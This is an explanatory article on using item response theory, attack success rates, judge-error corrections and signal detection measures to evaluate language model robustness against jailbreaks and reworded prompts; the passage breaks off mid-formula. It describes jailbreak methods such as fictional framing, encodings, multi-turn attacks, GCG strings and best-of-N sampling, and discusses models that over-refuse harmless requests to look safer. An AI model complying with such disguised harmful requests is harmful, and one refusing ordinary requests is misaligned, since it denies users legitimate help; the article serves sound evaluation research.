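# Item response theory and adaptive testing for measuring language model robustness

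## Robustness scores and the idea behind item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. Psychometricians, who measure mental traits, developed it around the middle of the twentieth century for educational and military examinations. IRT treats the chance of a right answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the test-takers' answers. AI researchers have borrowed it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some use it to measure robustness, meaning how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone alters its prompts or writes prompts to make it fail.

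In most robustness tests, a tester sends a model a few hundred prompts meant to make it fail and reports the percentage that succeed. That percentage depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a low failure rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of each prompt separately from the robustness of each model. With those estimates, a tester can also use computerized adaptive testing (CAT), in which a program chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. This may allow a short test to measure robustness as well as a long one.

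### Reworded questions and disguised requests

A tester might give a model the multiple-choice question "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?" The tester can then reorder the sentence ("During photosynthesis, plants take in which gas?") or misspell two of its words, and the right answer is still carbon dioxide. If the model picks carbon dioxide for the original and oxygen for the altered version, either the first answer was a lucky guess or a change that should not matter made the model answer incorrectly.

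In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on eight models, with questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks (public sets of test questions). A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. For each type of alteration, the researchers recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst version. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points for seven of the eight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and its standardized wording may have made some questions easier. Typos and other damage to individual words lowered every model's accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered accuracy by less than one point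 for GPT-5 and by almost 22 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

A model's rank depends partly on which alteration the tester happens to pick. Romanou and colleagues found that, in 63% of cases, a single alteration changed the ranking among the study's six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Refusal needs a different test. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A model that refuses the plain request may still comply when an attacker places it in a fictional scene or an unusual encoding. This kind of disguise is called a jailbreak, and the test counts how often the model still refuses when one is used.

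MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, measures behavior both with and without the disguise in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. Its "Resilience Gap" is the rate of non-violating responses at baseline minus the rate under attack, with the same evaluators for both. A model that responds acceptably to 95% of plain requests and 70% of disguised ones would have a gap of 25 percentage points. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack than at baseline, even though the attacks were all public and widely known. MLCommons withheld the models' names from its public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so readers cannot use the results to choose between products.

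Both sorts of test produce a list of passes and failures. A pass is always the robust response, either the right answer despite the rewording or a refusal despite the disguise. An item is one scored test prompt, with its attack, sampling settings and scoring rule fixed. A model can pass every refusal item by refusing everything, so Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends mixing in harmless requests that a model ought to answer.

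### Attack success rate

Refusal tests usually report failures as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains the unwanted response under a stated counting rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the steps for measuring it. The tester starts with a set of harmful requests and transforms each one, for instance by adding text to it. The target model responds to the transformed prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another language model, then marks whether the attack succeeded. With 200 harmful requests and one attempt at each, 30 successes give an ASR of 15% and a pass rate of 85%.

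People use these figures to conclude that one system is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often doesn't support these conclusions. They compare the situation to a medical trial. A two-year survival rate under a new treatment can't be compared with a three-year rate under an old one to show that the new treatment is better, because the two rates measure different things. Similarly, an ASR estimates the chance of success over some population of harmful requests, under particular conditions of attack. Two ASRs from different populations estimate different things, even if the attackers had the same number of attempts and the judge made no errors.

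The choice of attack can change a model's ASR considerably. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-turn attacks, where the attacker sends one message, and multi-turn attacks, where the attacker keeps the conversation going. ASRs ranged from about 2% to 65% under single-turn attacks and from about 8% to 88% under multi-turn attacks. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, had ASRs more than 54 percentage points higher under multi-turn attacks, while the ASRs of three Amazon Nova models were lower. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points, so a reader who compared one model's single-turn rate with another's multi-turn rate would learn very little about which was more robust.

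One response is to give every model every attack, which restores comparability within the study but is expensive. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2023 figure of more than 4,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 in access fees, for running a single model through HELM, a broad benchmark suite. For safety testing, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, assembled eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and tested up to 192 models on them. If every model answers every item, that comes to about a million responses, each of which must also be judged. Much of that effort is wasted on items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, because they do almost nothing to distinguish one model from another.

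Cutting the test at random saves money but makes the result less precise. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, which is wide enough to cover both a good model and a mediocre one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work with the same warning about small evaluations in general. Evaluators would like a measure that needs few prompts and gives comparable scores even when two models have faced different ones, and examination boards wanted the same for their students long before language models existed.

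### How examiners separated people from questions

The older approach to test scores, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus random error. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, explain that the true score is the average a person would get if they could take the same test in the same situation over and over. This ties the true score to the test, so the same student has a higher true score on an easy test than on a hard one. An ASR depends on its test in the same way.

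The solution was to put people and questions on one scale. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone took an early step in 1925, when he placed each question at the point on the ability scale where half the test-takers would answer it correctly. He also plotted the share of correct answers against school grade and got S-shaped curves. In 1946 Ledyard Tucker, Thurstone's former assistant, described such a curve mathematically with the cumulative normal distribution. Frederic Lord, of the American testing organization ETS, developed the idea into a full theory in a 1952 monograph. Lord's curves relate the chance of a correct answer to a latent trait, which testers can't observe directly and must infer from the answers. In the late 1950s the statistician Allan Birnbaum, working on reports for the US Air Force,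 replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and is much easier to work with. Birnbaum's chapters in a 1968 book contain the formulas that most testers still use.

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, independently arrived at much the same model. He began in 1952 with data from a Danish military examination and published a monograph in 1960. In it, the chance of a correct answer is ξ/(ξ+δ), where ξ is the person's proficiency and δ is the difficulty of the problem. Someone whose proficiency is twice the difficulty succeeds two times in three. Writing ξ as exp(θ) and δ as exp(b) turns Rasch's formula into the simplest logistic model.

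According to Clauser and colleagues, Rasch did not at first see what was special about his formula. In 1959 he showed the work to his former mentor, the economist Ragnar Frisch, whose astonishment drew Rasch's attention to the main point, that the formula lets one separate the parameters of the persons from those of the questions. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are ξ/δ. When one person's odds are divided by another's on the same question, δ cancels, leaving the ratio of their proficiencies, which is the same whichever question they both answered.

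### The three logistic models

Applied to robustness, the test-taker is a language model and its position on the trait is θ (theta), with a higher θ meaning a more robust model. Stanford AIMS Lab writes the formula as the chance that a model resists an attack, so that weak attacks become easy items and strong attacks hard ones. The one-parameter model, equivalent to Rasch's, is

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

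Here b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as θ. Only the gap between them matters. When θ equals b the model passes half the time. Above that point passes become more likely than failures, and below it less likely. The two-parameter model, and the main one for what follows, adds a discrimination parameter a:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of a pass rises with θ near the item's difficulty, b. The slope of the curve at θ = b is a/4, so doubling a doubles the slope there. The following values are calculated from the formula.

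| θ − b | P(pass), a = 0.5 | P(pass), a = 1 | P(pass), a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

When an item has a = 2, models one unit below its difficulty nearly always fail it, and models one unit above nearly always pass. An item with a = 0.5 barely separates these models. Steep items, those with a high a, are therefore more useful, provided that their difficulty is near the θ of the model being tested. Adaptive tests choose items by Fisher information, which combines both considerations.

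The three-parameter model allows for lucky passes:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The parameter c is a floor, the chance that a test-taker with a very low θ passes. A floor near 25% makes sense for a multiple-choice question with four options, since a test-taker can pass by guessing. Adding c also changes the meaning of b slightly, because the chance of a pass at θ = b is now (1 + c)/2 instead of one half. Refusal items have no obvious counterpart to guessing, although a model too weak to understand an encoded request might reply with gibberish and be scored as passing.

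Psychometricians once disagreed on principle about how many parameters to use. In a 1992 debate in San Francisco, described by Clauser and colleagues, Benjamin Wright argued that real measurement requires Rasch's one-parameter model, and that if the data do not fit, one should get better data. Ronald Hambleton replied that the model has to fit the data. Testing organizations today mostly use one-parameter models, but their reasons are closer to Hambleton's than to Wright's, because they choose these models for being practical and working with modest samples.

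Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence for the second parameter, discrimination, on eight safety benchmarks, where they score a refusal of a harmful request as a pass. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. They found little evidence for a third parameter. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on one benchmark according to one criterion, and on none according to a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

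The θ scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so testers fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the average of a reference group of models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a score of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the group's average. The score doesn't measure safety in absolute terms, because if every model in the group is easy to break, the average model is too.

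### Two models and two sets of attacks

Suppose that every item has a = 1. Model A has θ = 1 and is tested on 100 attacks of difficulty 1, so its chance of resisting each is 1/(1 + exp(0)), or 50%. Model B has θ = 0 and is tested on 100 different attacks of difficulty −1, so its chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. B is the weaker model, but its easier attacks make it look much safer, with a reported ASR of 27% compared with 50% for A.

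A tester who knows the difficulties can undo this. Solving the two-parameter formula for θ gives

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the pass rate and ln the natural logarithm. For A, p is 0.5 and the logarithm is 0, so θ = 1 + 0 = 1. For B, p is 0.73 and the logarithm is very nearly 1, so θ = −1 + 1 = 0. The order is now right. With 100 attacks each, the standard error of either estimate is a little over 0.2 at most, small beside the gap of one unit.

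From the same numbers, we can predict how the two models would have done had they traded tests. A would resist 88% of the easy attacks, against B's 73%, and B would resist 27% of the hard ones, against A's 50%. A's lead is 15 percentage points on the easy set and 23 on the hard set, so the gap in raw rates depends on the attacks even when both models face the same ones. But A's odds of a pass are about 2.7 times B's on either set, because of Rasch's cancellation. The cancellation carries over to the two-parameter model here because all the items share one value of a.

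According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the advantage of θ over a raw pass rate is that the estimate stays on a common scale when different models answer different items. But this requires accurate item difficulties. A tester who wrongly assumed that both sets of attacks had difficulty 0 would apply the same formula and get θ = 0 for A and θ = 1 for B, which are the true values swapped.

The correction is valid only if three conditions hold. First, the item parameters must be stable. An attack's a and b must be the same for every model that faces it, and they must not change between calibration, when the tester estimates them from the answers of a reference group of models, and the day of the test. In the example, the easy attacks must have a difficulty of −1 for model B when it is tested.

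The items must also measure a single trait, so that one number per model accounts for the differences between models on these items. Psychometricians call this assumption unidimensionality. The difficulties 1 and −1 are on the same scale only if both sets of attacks test the same property. If they do, and the items discriminate equally, switching to harder attacks lowers every model's pass rate.

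The last condition is local independence, which Sijtsma and Junker describe as meaning that once θ is known, the other answers don't help predict the answer to an item. The chance of passing two items is then the product of the separate chances. Model A, with a 50% chance of resisting each of two attacks, should resist both 25% of the time. People can break this condition by learning from one question to the next, or by having special knowledge that helps with several questions. Attacks that are near-copies of each other would also break it. If A either resists both or falls to both, its chance of resisting both is 50%, and the second answer adds no information. A hundred answers of that kind would provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones, so the standard error of 0.2 would be too small.

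## Turning attacks and responses into scored items

An IRT model takes as input a response matrix, a table of passes and failures with one row per language model and one column per item. Every entry in a column has to come from the same item, or the column has no single difficulty to estimate. This is easy on a school test because every student reads the same question and the examiners use the same answer key. An attack on a language model has more parts, and changing any of them can make the item harder or easier.

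### What an attack item consists of

A tester has to fix six things to define an item. The first two are the goal, which is what the attacker wants (such as instructions for a phishing scam), and the attack method, which is how the attacker disguises or alters the request. The other four are the number of attempts, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), any system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message), and the judge that marks the answer. For example, a request for phishing instructions only becomes an item when the tester places it in a particular fictional scene, sends it once with no system prompt at a stated temperature, and has a particular version of a particular judge mark the answer.

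Keeping the attack method the same for every model is simple when the attack is a set text, but harder when the attack adapts to the model it targets. A program that rewrites its prompt after every refusal will send different prompts to different models, so the entries in an item's column no longer come from one prompt. A tester can instead keep the program the same and treat its whole run as a single item, but the item's difficulty then depends on the attacking program too. Even with the same list of goals, tests differ if their attacks are developed under different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues add that some attackers tune an attack on the same requests that they later use to score it, and that some craft a separate attack for each goal while others need one that works for all of them.

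For recent models, the settings include how long the model reasons before it answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, and they list the level for each model they tested. A tester could also treat the reasoning level or the system prompt as part of the test-taker, so that one model at two reasoning levels fills two rows of the matrix. Either choice works if the tester states it and applies it consistently.

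Chouldechova and colleagues combine these choices into what they call a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a definition of success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack. They argue that two ASRs support a comparison when the quantities behind them are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the test measures those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Differences in the number of attempts violate the first requirement, while badly chosen requests and unreliable judges violate the second.

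### One attempt and the best of K

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on the chat model Llama 2 13B. GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request, had an ASR of 31%. The new attack, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, had an ASR of 89%. But the study sampled only one response per request for GCG, compared with 392 for Generation Exploitation (eight under each of 49 settings). A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

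Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the attacker makes K = 392 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 98% of the time, and a model that resists 99 attempts in 100 would look almost completely vulnerable.

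To find out how much of the 89% came from this way of counting, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the ASR for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly every setting, but the best-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely for those requests.

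They then tested 160 plain requests from another study without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as harmful. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-K figure for a new attack should first show that it beats sending the plain request K times.

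In IRT terms, a best-of-K item is much harder than a single attempt. If P is the chance of passing one attempt, the chance of passing all K is P^K. The values below come from the two-parameter formula for an attack with a = 1 and a single-attempt difficulty of 0.

| Attempts (K) | θ at which a model passes half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 4.3 |
| 392 | 6.3 |

On a scale where the standard deviation among models is 1, few models will be near 6.3. A tester needs such hard items to tell very robust models apart, but K has to be part of the item's definition. The curve P^K also isn't exactly logistic, so the two-parameter model will fit a best-of-K item only approximately.

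A tester who has collected K responses could record how many of them were passes. This count distinguishes a model that resists nine of ten attempts from one that resists none, although both fail a best-of-10 item.

### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Another problem with the same 160 requests was that models often complied with them without any jailbreak. In the study they came from, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy and answering two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because the request asked whether the model could do something rather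 than asking it to do it.

A model that answers the dating question sensibly is scored as failing. An item that nearly every model fails looks just like a very strong attack, so calibration may not detect the mistake, and someone has to read the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues also object to comparing ASRs between categories of harm. The people who write the lists of requests don't match difficulty across categories, so a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the adult-content requests were easier to get answered.

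### How judge errors change the score

Let α be the true attack success rate, by whatever definition of success the tester has adopted. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The real successes contribute TPR·α to the observed rate, and the failed attacks contribute FPR·(1 − α), so

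observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

One of two equally robust models can look much worse if the judge has a higher false positive rate (FPR) on its responses. Suppose both models have an α of 0.10 and the judge catches 90% of real successes on each. On the first model's responses the FPR is 0.05, so the observed rate is 0.09 + 0.045, or 13.5%. The second model's wordier refusals cause more judging errors and the FPR is 0.15, so its observed rate is 0.09 + 0.135, or 22.5%. False positives have such a large effect here because there are nine failed attacks for every success.

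Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't help much when comparing models' attack success rates (ASRs). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. The attack succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

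A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the second model above, this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.10, the correct value. But the tester needs separate error rates for each model, and probably for each attack, which means paying people to label samples from each.

IRT doesn't make this correction by itself. If all the items have a = 1 and the same difficulty, the observed pass rates of 86.5% and 77.5% give the two models θ estimates about 0.6 apart, although their true θ is equal. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this as differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item is harder for one group than for another at equal θ.

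Judge errors also distort the item's curve when the error rates are the same for every model. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a model that always gives in still passes 10% of the time, and a model that never gives in passes only 95% of the time. The 10% acts like the guessing floor c in the three-parameter model, except that it comes from the judge's mistakes instead of lucky guesses.

Best-of-K counting makes false positives worse. If the judge has a 5% false positive rate and errs independently on each response, a model that never complies will be scored as broken on 92% of goals (1 − 0.95^50) after 50 attempts at each.

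### How often judges are wrong

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models under several attacks. People judged only 22% of the responses harmful, although an automated judge had flagged all of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the accuracy of four other automated judges was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and up to 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

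Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterward.

These results are alarming, and they show that a "success" from an automated judge can be weak evidence, especially after thousands of attempts. They don't show that judges in general are no better than chance. People labeled only responses that one judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to mark. The labelers also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, and a judge that looks for usable content will disagree with them on those responses.

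Judges do much better on other samples. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same underlying language model for the five methods that need one. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The weaker methods had trouble with the second set, which excludes refusals. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on that set, but only 64.7% of the attacks it marked as successful had actually succeeded. A judge that always answered "failed" would have been 78% accurate, because 257 of the 330 responses were failed attacks.

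Timm and colleagues checked their judge, a combination of three automated scores, against human labels for 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. If those miss rates held in a full test with no false positives, a true attack success rate of 50% would be measured as about 44% for cyberattacks and 34% for biology. The rates may not carry over exactly, because Timm and colleagues balanced two-thirds of the sample by the judge's own verdicts. Two human annotators who labeled the same responses also disagreed on some of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

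The language model inside the judge can matter as much as the judging method. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and swapped the judge model. For one attack, the reported attack success rate was 6% with one judge model and 88% with another. The judge also guided the attack as it ran, so some of that gap may come from real differences in the attacks. All the judge models were small. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, shows a gap of about 30% between two newer judges on the same target models.

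Davis and colleagues address this by having a language model read only the response and reconstruct the request it answers, then checking whether the reconstruction matches the original better than several decoys do. This method cut the 82-point spread to 12 points. It rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes, so its ASRs tend to be too low. For item response analysis, a judge with consistent errors may be better than a more accurate one whose errors depend on the model being tested, because consistent errors affect every row of the matrix alike.

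### Binary, graded and fractional scores

So far a response has either passed or failed. Binary scoring is simple and fits the two-parameter model directly, but it does not record how bad a failure was. A vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions may each count as one failure.

Pass/fail scoring also requires deciding how to count answers that are neither safe nor unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o sorted a small Llama model's answers to harmful requests into safe, unsafe and invalid. None of the English answers was invalid, but of the Swahili answers, 129 were unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. Counting the invalid Swahili answers as passes gives an attack success rate of 41%, and leaving them out gives 59%.

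Graded scoring uses several ordered categories. The usual IRT model for it is the graded response model, in which every category above the lowest has its own threshold b_k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

Suppose a robustness item has three scores: 1 for full compliance, 2 for partial compliance and 3 for refusal. Let a = 1, with thresholds of −1 for a score of at least 2 and 1 for a score of 3. A model with θ = 0 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 2 and a 27% chance of scoring 3, so it complies fully 27% of the time, complies partially 46% of the time and refuses 27% of the time. If a tester collapses these scores into pass and fail, the result is a two-parameter item with a difficulty of −1 if partial compliance counts as a pass and 1 if it counts as a failure. Two laboratories that classify partial compliance differently will therefore have items two units apart in difficulty,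 even if they use the same attack.

The extra detail is useful only if the judge applies the scale consistently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model to check this for seven judge models. They treated each evaluated text as a test-taker, with its quality as θ, and each wording of the judge's instructions as an item. They made small changes to the instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much the judge's use of the scale varied between versions. They also estimated what share of the variation in the quality estimates reflected real differences between texts, treating 0.7 as the minimum acceptable share.

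None of the seven judges was acceptable on every criterion. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o varied by 6% between versions, within Choi and colleagues' 10% limit, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini varied by 60%. More detailed instructions generally made the judges steadier. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale made the quality estimates more reliable, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. The figures don't transfer to jailbreaks, because the judges rated summaries, conversations and images, but a safety laboratory could run the same check on its own judge.

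Davis and colleagues found a similar weakness in StrongREJECT, a widely used safety rubric that rates responses from 0 (harmless) to 1. With small judge models, ordinary refusals scored about 0.3 on average. A cutoff at 0.5 removes much of this error, but averaging the raw scores would make a model that refused everything appear to be about 30% of the way to full compliance.

Fractional scoring records a probability between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model assigns to the right option in an altered multiple-choice question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits binary and fractional scores together by assuming that both have the same expected value, given by the two-parameter curve. In the paper's simulations, probability scores were much more informative than binary scores. Adding 50 models with probability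 scores to 100 models with binary scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with binary scores.

The assumption of equal expected values is easy to violate. A model that assigns 60% to the right option scores 0.6 on the fractional scale, but if it always gives its most probable answer, it scores 1 on the binary scale. Takayama and Shimizu saw this in data on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Among 22 models with both kinds of score, the binary records tended to give higher ability estimates. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers removed much of the gap in average scores.

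Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to read off. For refusal items, the nearest substitute is the share of repeated attempts that the model passes. A judge's score of 0.6 measures how harmful one response was, not how often the model would produce it, so it can't serve as a substitute.

### Why a robustness test needs harmless requests

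Fixing the attack and checking the judge still leaves the problem of the model that passes by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adapted to the study of perception, offers a way to separate good discrimination from a general readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

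d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first number, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, c, is the refusal threshold (unrelated to the guessing parameter). A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. Model B refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 28.7% of harmless ones. Its d′ is also 2.56, so it is no better than A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but its c is −0.72, so it refuses more readily. A test made up entirely of harmful requests would make B look clearly more robust, with an ASR of 2.3% against A's 10%, and would not show that B refuses almost three times as many harmless requests.

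Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures on 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt among eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification. The average c was 0.55 under the instruction to answer and 0.30 under the instruction to refuse, and c was lower under the instruction to refuse in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The evidence comes mostly from the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 850 requests each, because the three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 each. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image to a request can also shift the threshold in models that accept images.

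A developer could therefore lower a model's ASR by adding one cautious sentence to the system prompt, without making the model better at recognizing attacks. Testers can detect this by including harmless requests, ideally disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. A helpful answer to a harmless request counts as a pass, but these items need a separate score at first, because refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones may be different traits.

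## Estimating how difficult each attack prompt is

The two-parameter formula needs a difficulty b and a discrimination a for every attack. Testers can't determine these values by reading the prompt, so they estimate them from the answers of a reference group of language models, a process called calibration.

Calibrating attack prompts is difficult mostly because there are too few models to test them on. School examiners calibrate questions on thousands of students, while safety testers usually have a couple of hundred language models at most, many of them closely related.

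### Collecting and cleaning the responses

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest item response study of safety benchmarks so far. Five of their eight benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. One contains harmless requests that look harmful, one contains health requests whose harm depends on context, and one tests whether answers are true. The researchers sent each item once to each of up to 192 models, at temperature zero and with a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per response. Each benchmark's prescribed judge then scored the responses. Disguised attacks raise the same estimation problems, but the item values don't carry over to them because most of the harmful requests in the study come without a jailbreak.

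A tester should check the response matrix before fitting a model to it. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) calibrated a benchmark for AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for working on software. Bulut recalculated any published success rates from the agents' item-level files and found that two of the files were broken. One agent had a published rate of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as a failure. If that file had stayed in the matrix, the agent would have appeared extraordinarily weak.

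The next step is to drop items on which every model had the same result. If every model refuses a request, a difficulty of −5 fits the data well, −10 fits even better, and there is no best value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these items and the unanswered ones, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Items that every model fails are better set aside than deleted. Some may be harmless requests mislabeled as attacks, but the others may be the strongest attacks in the set, and testers will want them back when a more robust model appears.

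Real response matrices also have missing entries. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, removed duplicate questions, questions with answers from fewer than 30 models, and models with fewer than 30 answers, then left the remaining missing entries out of the calculation. Leaving them out is safe only if the reason an entry is missing is unrelated to how the model would have scored. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, judge failures left at least one unscored item for 35 of the 169 models that had otherwise answered everything. Such entries aren't missing at random if the judge fails mostly on garbled or evasive responses.

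### Fitting the curves

Fitting rests on the likelihood, which is the probability that the formula gives to the observed passes and failures under some proposed set of values. The awkward part is that the tester knows neither the difficulty of the items nor the θ of the models. Marginal maximum likelihood, the usual method, treats each language model as a random draw from a population and averages over the values that its θ might have. The likelihood of one model's row of answers is

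L = ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1−xⱼ) φ(θ) dθ,

where xⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed, Pⱼ(θ) is the item's curve, and φ is the assumed distribution of θ, usually a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Local independence is what allows the tester to multiply the items together. The method then looks for the a and b values that make the product of all the rows as large as possible.

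Software usually estimates the item values with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The expectation step calculates the probability of each value of θ for each model, given its answers and the current item values. For example, suppose θ can only be −1, 0 or 1, with starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and a model passes an item with a = 1 and b = 0. The probabilities of a pass at the three values of θ are 27%, 50% and 73%. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 13%, 50% and 37%. The algorithm then counts this model as 13% of a test-taker at −1, 50% of one at 0 and 37% of one at 1. The maximization step adds up these fractional test-takers over all the models and fits a new curve to each item. The two steps repeat until the item values barely change.

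They would never settle on a single answer without a fixed origin and unit. Besides shifting the whole scale, a tester can stretch it without changing any prediction of the two-parameter model. If θ = 2, b = 1 and a = 1, then a(θ − b) is 1. Halving θ and b and doubling a gives 2 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 1. In general, for any number m and any positive s, the replacements

θ* = (θ − m)/s, b* = (b − m)/s, a* = s·a

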